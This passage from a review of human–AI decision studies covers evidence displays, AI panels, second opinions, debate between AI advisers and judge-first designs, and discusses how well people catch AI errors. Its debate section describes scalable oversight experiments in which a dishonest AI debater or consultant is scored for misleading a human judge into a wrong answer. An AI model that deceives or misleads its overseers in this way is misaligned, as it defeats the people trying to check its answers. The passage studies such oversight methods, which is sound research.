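| Minutes for the task | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

Hiding the recommendation reduced agreement with wrong answers by about 20 points in both groups, but agreement with right answers fell far less among people who saw evidence on all three prices. The group averages imply a *d′* of 0.61 for them, compared with 0.28 for people who saw the recommendation and 0.12 for people who saw evidence with the price hidden. The higher *d′* suggests that they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they took no extra time.

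By the break-even rule, replacing the recommendation with evidence on all three prices would raise accuracy only if the model is right less than about 76% of the time. That limit drops to about 61% if half of the people who no longer choose the model's wrong price choose the other wrong price instead.

The Brier score also improved modestly. Le and colleagues calculate it as the average squared difference between a participant's stated confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Someone who stated a confidence of 0.5 in every answer would score 0.25, better than any of the three groups.

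Le and colleagues then asked another 95 people to explain their choices. Those who saw evidence on every price but no recommendation referred to the evidence more often than the other groups did, and some noticed when two prices had similar support. But for one house whose true price was high, the evidence favoured "medium" and everyone in this group chose it, so removing the recommendation had not protected them from the model's error. People who saw a recommendation sometimes overruled it based on the facts about the house, for instance because they thought the model had not accounted for its age.

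### A second test without a benefit

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such gain. He asked 375 participants in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, given 20 facts about each. He drew the four from a set of 20 cases, 15 of which the model got right. Some participants worked without the model, and others saw its estimate, its evidence, or both. The evaluative group had to press buttons to see the evidence for and against.

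| | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

Kornowicz had predicted that the evaluative group, which could request evidence, would do best, but it had the worst average. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Based on the averages and their spread, evidence on request did somewhere between 0.008 better and 0.068 worse than no AI, so any benefit on this task was probably too small to be useful.

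Only 63% of the evaluative group opened the evidence every time. When they later described how they had decided, 55% of the group mentioned at least one fact about the people they had assessed, compared with 92% of those who worked alone. Kornowicz suggests that people may have left some of the thinking to the system even though it gave them no answer.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Le and colleagues showed people the evidence unprompted, whereas Kornowicz made them request it. His question also had only two answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other, and there was no overlooked third answer for the display to reveal. Le and colleagues had no group without AI, and evidence may have beaten a recommendation in their experiment because the recommendation was wrong half the time and therefore easy to beat.

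The word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller also tested combinations of the two approaches. The recommendation alone made people readier to say that a theme was present (a change in *c* of −0.19 compared with no AI). Adding an explanation and uncertainty cues was associated with a larger drop in *c* (−0.34). When people could explore alternatives alongside the recommendation, the drop was about the same as with the recommendation alone (−0.21). Only people who explored evidence without a recommendation were about as ready to say that a theme was present as people working alone.

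The shift, which Benk and Miller call a hidden bias, was not necessarily harmful. People without AI were very reluctant to say that a theme was present (a *c* of about 1.2, where zero is neutral), so the recommendation moved people closer to neutral. A similar shift could be dangerous if it led a forensic analyst to accuse an innocent person, but welcome if it helped a doctor who keeps missing tumours. No design made people significantly better at telling real themes from false ones.

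Evidence without a recommendation also helps only if people know what the evidence is about. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people making nutrition decisions learned more with explanations without recommendations than with no AI. Le and colleagues suggest that the link between the explanation and the answer was easier to see in that experiment than in their own house-price task, where people often ignored the evidence when they did not know which price it concerned.

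In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose building evaluative AI systems on computational argumentation, which represents claims and the arguments for and against them in a form a computer can evaluate. They also envisage several models deliberating with one another. This is a position paper, so it is not yet known whether these proposals would help reviewers.

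### Alternative diagnoses or step-by-step reasoning

Doctors keep alternatives in view by using a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's findings. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) compared such lists with step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. In late 2025, the researchers gave 101 US radiologists 20 short cases, each with at least one scan, and asked them to type in a diagnosis.

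One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its five most likely diagnoses in order with a short comment on each, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

| | Radiologists | First diagnosis was right | Followed it when right | Followed it when wrong | Change in accuracy from no AI (95% confidence interval) |
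|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 24 | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 30 | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 91–94% | 30% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

(The ranges cover cases where the explanation was correct and cases where it contained errors.)

Step-by-step reasoning for one diagnosis scored 9.7 points higher than the list of five diagnoses and 7.2 points higher than the diagnosis alone. This is some evidence against the view that reviewers need to see alternatives, since the list scored lowest.

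In one case, GPT-4's list of five possible diagnoses left out the correct one. A woman who had been blind in one eye for years had a mass in that eye socket and signs of cancer elsewhere, caused by a melanoma of the eye. The list included metastatic carcinoma and sarcoidosis but not melanoma. GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning linked the long blindness to a tumour that began in the eye, and reached melanoma. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete, which makes a doctor less likely to think of a sixth.

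That cannot explain all of the difference. The right diagnosis was on the list in 16 of the 20 cases, as often as the step-by-step reasoning reached it. In three of those cases it was in second place, so the radiologist had to choose it over the model's first choice. The list was still a recommendation, because it ranked the diagnoses and labelled the first as the best fit. Evaluative AI makes no recommendation, so the list's failure does not test Miller's proposal.

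The formats also changed how often GPT-4 was right. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases for radiologists with the list and four for those with step-by-step reasoning, so some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice. Step-by-step reasoning remained ahead when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but not when they kept only the cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong. Accuracy on those cases was 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis only. These high scores suggest that GPT-4 was right in most of those cases, which left few errors that a better format could help radiologists catch.

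Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists judge whether to follow the model. The figures support this when reasoning is compared with the list, but not when it is compared with the diagnosis alone. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30%) as without it (25% to 31%). They also followed right diagnoses at least as often when the reasoning contained errors (94.0%) as when it was correct (90.8%). If they had been checking the steps, errors should have made them less likely to follow the diagnosis.

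The paper also reports that GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists. Radiologists shown its step-by-step reasoning rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, but they can have reached the correct diagnosis in no more than about 37% of the cases it got wrong. The limit is this low because they accepted nine in ten of its correct diagnoses yet still scored below its 80% accuracy. The reasoning showed how GPT-4 had reached a wrong diagnosis but could not supply the right one.

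### When photographs and specifications disagree

A system that combines several kinds of information can show which conclusion each kind supports on its own. If a scan points to one diagnosis and the blood tests to another, seeing the conflict might help the doctor decide what to investigate.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* tested this with used cars. Its 240 participants judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable. GPT-5.1 had assessed each listing from the photographs alone, from the written specifications alone, and from both together. Everyone saw the combined recommendation, and half also saw the two separate ones. The researchers chose listings so that the combined recommendation was right 75% of the time, both when the separate ones agreed and when they disagreed.

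| | Followed right advice | Rejected wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and specifications agreed, combined advice only | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| Agreed, separate advice shown | 80.0% | 25.0% |
| Photographs and specifications disagreed, combined advice only | 68.8% | 46.2% |
| Disagreed, separate advice shown | 69.4% | 46.7% |

People followed the recommendation more often when they saw evidence that agreed with it, whether the recommendation was right or wrong, but seeing conflicting evidence had almost no effect. Because the recommendation was usually right, accuracy rose by 3.8 points on the listings where the evidence agreed. The same change in behaviour would have lowered accuracy if the system had been right less than about 58% of the time.

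It was reasonable for participants to ignore the conflict, because the researchers had made it useless as a warning. In a working system, conflict may well be a sign of error, and people who received feedback might learn to use it. However, participants also treated agreement as confirmation without any evidence that it was. The researchers suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict. This would avoid the false reassurance, but nobody has yet shown that people would act on the warning.

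The reassurance was also false because both assessments came from GPT-5.1. They could share the same errors in valuing a car, so their agreement was much weaker support than agreement between two independent valuers.

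## Second advisers and opposing arguments

When a second adviser disagrees with a recommendation, the reviewer learns that at least one of them is wrong, which can expose an error she would have missed. But if both advisers make the same mistake, their agreement will probably make her surer of the wrong answer than a single adviser would have. GPT-5.1's two valuations of each used car carried this risk, as did the traffic light that averaged ratings from three language models.

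### What agreement is worth

Suppose a task has two possible answers, and two advisers are each right on 80 of 100 cases. If their errors are independent, the second adviser is right 80% of the time whether or not the first one is. If their errors overlap strongly, 18 of the 20 mistakes each adviser makes might be on the same cases.

| | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 78 |
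| Both wrong | 4 | 18 |
| Disagree | 32 | 4 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 94% | 81% |
| First adviser's errors exposed by disagreement | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Agreement is strong evidence when it comes from the independent advisers, but agreement between the overlapping advisers adds almost nothing to the 80% accuracy of either one alone. The overlapping advisers may still seem more dependable because they agree on 96 cases out of 100.

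The reviewer can use disagreements to find cases that need checking, but a disagreement alone doesn't show which adviser is right, since each is right in half of the disputed cases. If she tossed a coin each time, she would get 80 cases right, the same as with one adviser. If she could settle 60% of the disputes correctly, she would get about 83 right with the independent advisers and 80.4 with the overlapping ones. A third independent adviser could break the ties, and the majority would be right in about 90 cases.

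### Panels of three and five

In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested whether people benefit from larger panels of AI advisers. Their 348 participants in Japan made 50 yes-or-no predictions on one of three tasks: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. Participants answered, read advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. Each AI was a decision tree, a simple model that sorts cases using a series of questions about their recorded facts. GPT-4o wrote out the main reasons for each tree's predictions. Every tree was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases, so the advisers in larger panels were individually no more accurate than those in smaller ones.

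On the income task, average accuracy was 70.6% with one AI and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy rose from about 64% to 68%. Panel size made no significant difference to predictions about reoffending, and five AIs were not significantly better than one on any task. If the AIs had made independent errors, the majority would have been right 78% of the time with three and 84% with five. But they were all trained on the same 500 past cases, so they probably shared many errors.

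The next table covers panels of three. It shows how often participants adopted the majority's answer when it contradicted their own first answer.

| | Majority was right | Majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Income, all three agreed | 90% | 79% |
| Income, two against one | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending, all three agreed | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending, two against one | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, all three agreed | 59% | 68% |
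| Dating, two against one | 37% | 35% |

In every row, people followed wrong majorities about as often as right ones. They were treating the number of AIs that agreed as a confidence score, which was reasonable because unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. But once a panel was unanimous, they had little ability to spot its mistakes. (Unanimous errors that contradicted a correct first answer were rare, so these percentages are imprecise.)

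Tsuchiya and Baba recommend drawing attention to minority views, because people were less likely to adopt the majority's answer when one AI in a panel of five dissented. On the reoffending task, however, this looks more like general distrust than better scrutiny. With one AI dissenting, participants' adoption of correct majority answers fell from 68% to 35%, and they did not keep correct first answers significantly more often. When panels split three to two, advice did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and confidence fell on two of the three. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, though close splits probably also occurred on the hardest cases.

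The evidence that people felt pressure to conform is weaker than the evidence that they followed majorities. Average ratings of pressure from the AIs ranged from 1.1 to 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. People who felt more pressure changed their answers significantly more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. Some participants wrote that they felt they had to go along with the majority, but others described using it as a vote count. Giving the AIs faces, names and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor reliance, so the panels probably influenced people more through their advice than through social presence.

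### Second opinions, always or on request

*Does More Advice Help?*, by Zhuoran Lu, Dakuo Wang and Ming Yin, reports three experiments with second opinions from people. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15. In the first experiment, some of the 428 participants saw only the AI's answer, while the others also saw another crowdworker's answer on every review. The researchers chose these crowdworkers from 34 people who had judged the reviews alone: three who often agreed with the AI, three who agreed about half the time and three who seldom did.

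The peers who often agreed with the AI shared many of its mistakes. They agreed with 82% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones, so they were right about 72% of the time. If their errors had been independent of the AI's, they would have agreed with only 28% of its wrong answers. When one of these peers disagreed with the AI, the AI was right 57% of the time. When one of the peers who seldom agreed with the AI disagreed with it, the AI was right 74% of the time, almost the same as its overall 75%, so the disagreement carried practically no information.

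Participants relied less on the AI whenever a peer disagreed with it, whether or not the AI was right. With the peers who often agreed, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6. By the break-even rule, these changes improve accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 66% of the time. Accuracy did not change significantly here.

A second experiment, with 516 people, presented the same opinions as coming either from a peer or from another AI. The label did not significantly affect reliance, and accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

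The third experiment, with 336 people, let some participants click a button to request a second opinion. Only about a third of them ever did, but under-reliance still rose significantly across everyone who had the button. The results were more encouraging for 31 people who had requested opinions from the peers who often agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues matched each of them with a similar person who had no button. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among their matches, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. Accuracy was 73% among those who asked and 69% among their matches, a difference that could have been due to chance.

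Second opinions on request may work better because people can save them for doubtful cases, though those who asked did so only slightly more often when the AI was wrong (51% against 47%). Another possible explanation is that the people who asked were more careful to begin with, which matching participants on age, education and similar traits cannot rule out. Lu and colleagues suggest that a system could instead show a second opinion when its confidence is low. That would spare reviewers many misleading disagreements, but they would get no second opinion on errors the system made with high confidence.

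### How a debate works

A second opinion given without arguments leaves the reviewer to settle any disagreement alone. In a debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and try to expose flaws in each other's case. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They reasoned that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie, so an honest debater should have the advantage.

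*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) sets out a full version of the procedure for questions about short stories. The debaters have read the story, but the judge has not.

1. The judge reads the question and two possible answers, one of them correct, and states how likely she thinks each is.
2. The debaters write opening statements at the same time, each for an assigned answer. A statement can have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotation from the story. The software highlights quotations so that the judge knows they are genuine.
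3. The judge asks questions or comments, and updates her probabilities.
4. The debaters reply, and the judge decides whether to continue or stop.

The judge's score is the base-2 logarithm of her final probability for the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time she continued the debate. A judge who gives the correct answer 80% scores −0.32 before deductions, and one who gives it 20% scores −2.32, so confident mistakes lower the score most. If she currently gives the correct answer 80%, another round is worthwhile only if it would raise that probability to at least about 83%. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the probability the judge gives to that debater's answer, so the dishonest debater scores higher by misleading her.

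The usual comparison is consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

### From no benefit to a large one

The early experiments were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and to pick short supporting passages. Then 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds with each story. Some saw only the story, some also saw the passages, and some saw the passages and the arguments. The passages improved accuracy, but adding the arguments did not improve it further.

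One question was about what showed that a space pilot in a story was humble. The correct answer was that he did not realise a fashionable bar would treat him as a celebrity. The wrong answer was his behaviour when he received a gold watch. The writer arguing for it quoted genuine lines, but they showed that the pilot would have preferred something more practical, not that he was humble. Parrish and colleagues suspected that their arguments failed to help because neither writer had responded to the other.

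*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added rebuttals to the opposing arguments shown to judges. The sixteen judges, chosen for performing well in a pilot, had up to five minutes for each judgement and could decline to answer. They were right on 74.8% of questions and wrong on 17.5% without arguments, compared with 72.2% right and 20.7% wrong with arguments and rebuttals. The differences were not significant, and they nearly disappeared when the judges had a strong incentive to abstain if unsure.

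Michael and colleagues then tested judges who could not read the story. Nineteen people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 wrote the arguments instead, the two procedures did not differ.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, did find a difference with AI debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model selected the most persuasive. The debates ran for three rounds, and software marked which quotations matched the story. Human judges, who could not read the story themselves, were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with only the question and possible answers. In earlier research, people who could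 read the text scored 89% on similar questions.

The most obvious reason for the change is that the judges had different access to the story. Parrish's judges could search it themselves and already had the passages both sides had selected, so the arguments could add little. Michael's judges began close to 50% and learned about the story only through the debaters.

The new experiments by Michael and Khan also compared two advisers with one who was wrong half the time, whereas Parrish compared arguments with the evidence alone. A debate gives the judge quotations chosen by both sides, and Parrish's first experiment showed that such quotations can help without any argument. Some of debate's ten-point advantage over consultancy may therefore come from seeing both sides' evidence. A group that saw both sets of quotations but no arguments would have shown how much the arguments added.

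Practice may also have mattered. Michael's judges learned the correct answer after every debate, and Khan and colleagues trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who did best on their selection criteria. Debates might help untrained reviewers less.

### Claims that people already have views about

People are more likely to have opinions about vaccines than about an obscure science-fiction story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs to assess claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The AI advisers could refer to evidence, but the judges could not open the sources.

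Accuracy was 4% to 10% higher with debate than with a single adviser. People with mainstream beliefs gained up to 15.2% on COVID-19 claims, while sceptical people who had started out wrong, and so most needed correcting, gained only 4.7%.

The newest experiment with human judges suggests a more modest effect. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), 507 people judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The debates involved no hidden text and no marked quotations to check.

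Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident. The gain with debate was statistically significant, but it overstates how much debate helped, because people who start at 41% on a two-way choice would gain nearly nine points by switching to random guessing. Judging from the percentages, the debate group also had only about 92 people, and 92 people guessing at random would usually score between 40% and 60%.

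Pooling this group with people who read a debate before a group discussion gives better evidence that debate helped. Together they were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, clearly better than guessing. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, though they made up little more than a quarter of the total. Voting helped too. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion among the judges added nothing to the gain from reading the debate.

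| Experiment | What judges could consult | Accuracy in the comparison group | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, with rebuttals | Story for up to five minutes, selected passages | 74.8% (no arguments) | 72.2% |
| Michael | Genuine quotations only | 74% (one adviser) | 84% |
| Khan | Verified quotations only | 78% (one adviser) | 88% |
| Carro | The arguments only | 48.8% (one adviser) | 57.6% |

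In the experiments by Michael, Khan and Carro, judges were about nine or ten points more accurate with debate than with a single adviser. Judges who could rely on genuine quotations were far more accurate than those who could not, though the tasks differ too much to attribute the whole gap to the quotations. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used language models as judges in place of people, is also consistent with quotations helping. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly when the debaters had no text beyond what the judge could see.

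### Can a good advocate sell a wrong answer?

Khan and colleagues tested whether more persuasive debaters help judges find the correct answer or just make both answers equally convincing. They had 20 versions of four language models debate one another. Debaters that were more persuasive overall had a greater advantage when arguing for the correct answer, and judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive. But with a single adviser, greater persuasiveness helped advocates of wrong answers more, and judges became less accurate.

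The comparison between human debaters and GPT-4 by Michael and colleagues fits this pattern. Judges were more accurate with the more skilled humans than with GPT-4 in debates, but less accurate in consultancies. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had overlooked an important argument or piece of evidence. In 52% of the consultancies they got wrong, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence. This may explain the pattern, since greater skill would make such oversights rarer and obscured evidence more common.

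These results answer the objection only for questions about a text that debaters can quote. If one side quotes the pilot's indifference to his gold watch, the other can quote the scene in the bar, and the judge knows both passages are real. Khan's test of different levels of persuasiveness used AI judges, which may not be persuaded by the same things as people.

The objection looks much stronger where judges had nothing to check. Claude Opus 4.5 is far more capable than GPT-4-Turbo, yet Carro's judges chose the right side only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if both sides had been equally convincing.

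Unlike these judges, a reviewer in an institution knows which answer the system favours and may know how often it is right. Suppose the system is right 80% of the time, her errors are independent of its errors, and she finds the debater for the other answer more convincing. If debates lead her to the right answer 84% of the time, the system's recommendation has only a 43% chance of being right, and she should reject it. If debates lead her to the right answer 58% of the time, the recommendation has a 74% chance of being right, and she should still accept it.

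## Asking reviewers to judge before they see the recommendation

The calculation of when a reviewer should side with a debater assumed that her errors were independent of the system's. That may not hold if she reads the recommendation before she looks at the case. If the system's answer has swayed her, her agreement is weak evidence that the answer is right.

In a judge-first design, the reviewer records an answer before seeing the recommendation, which is meant to keep her judgement independent. Two-stage experiments on reliance use the same procedure, but they can measure its effect on people's decisions only if another group sees the recommendation straight away.

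### What a first answer should change

The main worry is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first value one sees. A radiologist whose software suggests BI-RADS category 4 may only consider whether she has a reason to change it. If she grades the mass first, she has to search the image and choose a category without that starting point. She also looks at areas the software would have left unmarked, so judging first might reduce errors of omission, which a confidence score or an explanation can hardly do.

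Recording an answer first also makes disagreement visible. A radiologist who sees the software's 4 and leans slightly towards a 3 may enter 4 without noticing that she disagreed. If she has already entered a 3, she has to choose between the two grades. Recording her grade first does not show her which one is right, and it cannot help when she and the software have independently made the same mistake.

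Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine, where doctors use checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and instructions to rule out an alternative. They cite evidence that such steps, taken at the moment of decision, improve diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand. They suggest that explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance because weighing each one is hard work. People instead form a general opinion of the system and follow or ignore it accordingly, a habit that cognitive forcing should interrupt.

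Instead of asking reviewers to record an answer first, a system can make them wait for its recommendation, in the hope that they form a hypothesis in the meantime and then check the explanation against it. It can also show the recommendation only on request. Unsolicited advice that contradicts someone's first idea can provoke resistance, and a person who has asked for advice may give it more attention. A system can also withhold part of an explanation, as in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) applies cognitive forcing to the plan an AI makes before it starts writing.

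Some evidence already supported judging first. Buçinca and colleagues cite work by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they first decided on their own and then saw the recommendation.

### Carbohydrates on a plate

Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of presenting an AI's advice with 199 crowdworkers: after participants had given their own answer, after a delay, or only on request. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten options. The simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each.

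The AI was right about three quarters of the meals. In the rest, it missed the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, so a participant could catch the error by comparing the AI's list with the plate.

| Condition | When the suggestion and explanation appeared |
|---|---|
| No AI | Never |
| Explanation | At once |
| Uncertainty | At once, with a confidence percentage if the AI was unsure |
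| On demand | When the participant clicked a button |
| Update | After the participant had recorded an answer, which she could then change |
| Wait | After 30 seconds, during which a message said that the AI was processing the image |

Later accounts sometimes misdescribe these conditions. For example, *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, mentions a checklist and a timer that stops people from answering too quickly. None of the six conditions used a checklist, and the 30-second wait delayed the AI's suggestion.

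Each participant worked under two conditions. Each condition had 12 scored meals, three of which came with wrong suggestions. The table shows how well participants picked the ingredient to replace. It combines the explanation and uncertainty conditions into one group and the three forcing designs into another, because the paper found no significant differences within either group.

| | No AI | Explanation or uncertainty | Forcing designs |
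|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points and more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. Accuracy rose by 19 points on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, which alone would have added nearly 5 points to the total, so people must have lost about 5 points on the meals where the AI was right. This estimate is rough because the averages come from separate statistical models, but it suggests that forcing made people somewhat more discerning and also more reluctant to accept any recommendation. With the same gains and losses, forcing would lower accuracy for any system that is right more than about 79% of the time.

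With forcing, people still followed nearly half of the AI's wrong suggestions. They found the right ingredient in 27% of those meals, compared with 49% for people who had no AI. Those who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion presumably also started near 49%. If they ended near the 27% average for the forcing designs, many of them abandoned a correct answer after seeing the suggestion.

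The result is also less favourable on a stricter measure that counts the whole decision, including the replacement. On that measure, people followed 30% of the wrong suggestions without forcing and 26% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. But the share of wholly correct decisions on meals with wrong suggestions rose significantly, from 3% to 9%.

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports them as a group but provides little evidence on whether recording an answer works better than waiting. A 30-second wait on each of 100 mammograms would add 50 minutes to a radiologist's work, while recording a first grade would take only as long as she needs to form it. Giving advice only on request takes the least time, but it relies on people knowing when they need help. In the film-review experiment by Lu and colleagues, people asked for a second opinion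 only slightly more often when the AI was wrong than when it was right.

### Who benefits, and who objects

Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the plain ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). The paper's abstract goes further, reporting that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. That claim rests mainly on correlations showing that people who trusted or liked a system less did better when it was wrong. But average trust (3.72 with forcing, 3.91 without) and willingness to use the system (3.62 and 3.78) did not differ significantly. Participants did not find the task harder with forcing either.

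Buçinca and colleagues also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median.

| When the AI was wrong | Higher need for cognition: plain, forcing | Lower need for cognition: plain, forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's choice of ingredient | 77%, 57% | 50%, 37% |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8%, 29% | 9%, 26% |
| Whole decision correct | 2%, 11% | 3%, 6% |

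The paper concludes that forcing mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, and might therefore widen the gap between them and others. The whole-decision gain was significant for them and not for the rest, which fits this conclusion. But that difference in significance doesn't establish that the two gains differ, and both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient. The evidence for a widening gap is therefore suggestive at best.

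Surprisingly, the people who enjoy effortful thinking followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions than the others did. The others were no better at spotting the AI's errors, but they made more mistakes of their own. In almost 40% of these meals, they chose a wrong ingredient that the AI had not suggested. A low rate of over-reliance can therefore come from poor performance as well as from good judgement.

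The people who gained most from forcing also liked it less. Their trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system from 3.75 to 3.44, while other people's ratings hardly changed. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist quoted in Communications of the ACM, expects professionals in medicine and law to tolerate this kind of friction better than consumers would. Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing only on cases where it is likely to change the outcome, but an institution would need a way to predict which cases those are.

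### Heart sounds and a failing system

The nutrition task is weak evidence about how a physician would review a system that slowly breaks down. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) simulated that situation in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. Their 48 participants, whom they call physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 heart sound recordings, saw two visual displays of each, and classified each recording as normal or abnormal.

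Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation just before they heard each recording. The others first listened to the recording, classified it and rated their confidence. They then saw the recommendation and could listen again and change their answer. In both groups, the AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants had read that the AI was 96% accurate in its developers' tests, and nobody told them about the decline.

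Schlicker and colleagues predicted that people who judged first would be better at overriding the failing system than people who saw the AI's recommendation first. Over all 40 recordings, the two groups did about equally well. In the last block, the judge-first group got 52% right and the AI-first group got 65%.

That last result is only weak evidence that judging first does harm. Each group had 24 people, and the difference amounts to one and a quarter of the block's ten recordings per person. The reported averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about −2 to 27 points. The significant result in the paper is an interaction (*p* = 0.037), meaning that the gap between the groups changed from block to block. The groups were level overall, so the judge-first group had probably done slightly better in earlier blocks. The safest reading is that judging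 first brought no clear benefit here.

In the last block, Schlicker and colleagues also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, to give participants an extra sign that something had gone badly wrong. They acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of these mismatched cues from the effect of an AI that was always wrong. The mismatch does not seem to have made the sounds harder to judge, because the judge-first group's first answers were no less accurate in this block than in earlier ones.

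The judge-first group's initial classifications were about as accurate as usual, but participants gave up some of the correct ones after seeing the AI's answers. Because there were only two possible classifications and the AI was always wrong, every switch to its answer turned a right answer into a wrong one. Participants had not seen the AI's answers when they first listened to the recordings, so something other than anchoring at that stage made them switch.

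The AI's advertised accuracy is the most likely cause. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time on her own and believes the AI is right 96% of the time. If their errors are independent and they disagree, she should think there is an 89% chance that the AI is right. Deferring to the AI is reasonable given those beliefs, but it is a mistake when the AI's true accuracy has fallen to 50%, because she is then right in 75% of their disagreements.

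To find this out, she would have to notice that she was disagreeing with the AI more often. With these figures, she would disagree with it on about 3 recordings in the first ten and 7 or 8 in the last ten. Only three people in each group reported the decline without a prompt, even though a design that makes disagreement visible should have made it obvious. When Schlicker and colleagues asked directly about changes in the system, 8 of the 24 who had judged first said it had become less reliable, compared with 10 of the 24 who had seen the AI's answer first.

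People who judged first seem to have blamed themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell from block to block although their accuracy did not, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues offer this explanation tentatively, since the analysis was exploratory. A lower figure than 96%, or a warning that accuracy can drift, might have led people to blame the AI instead, but no group in the experiment was given either.

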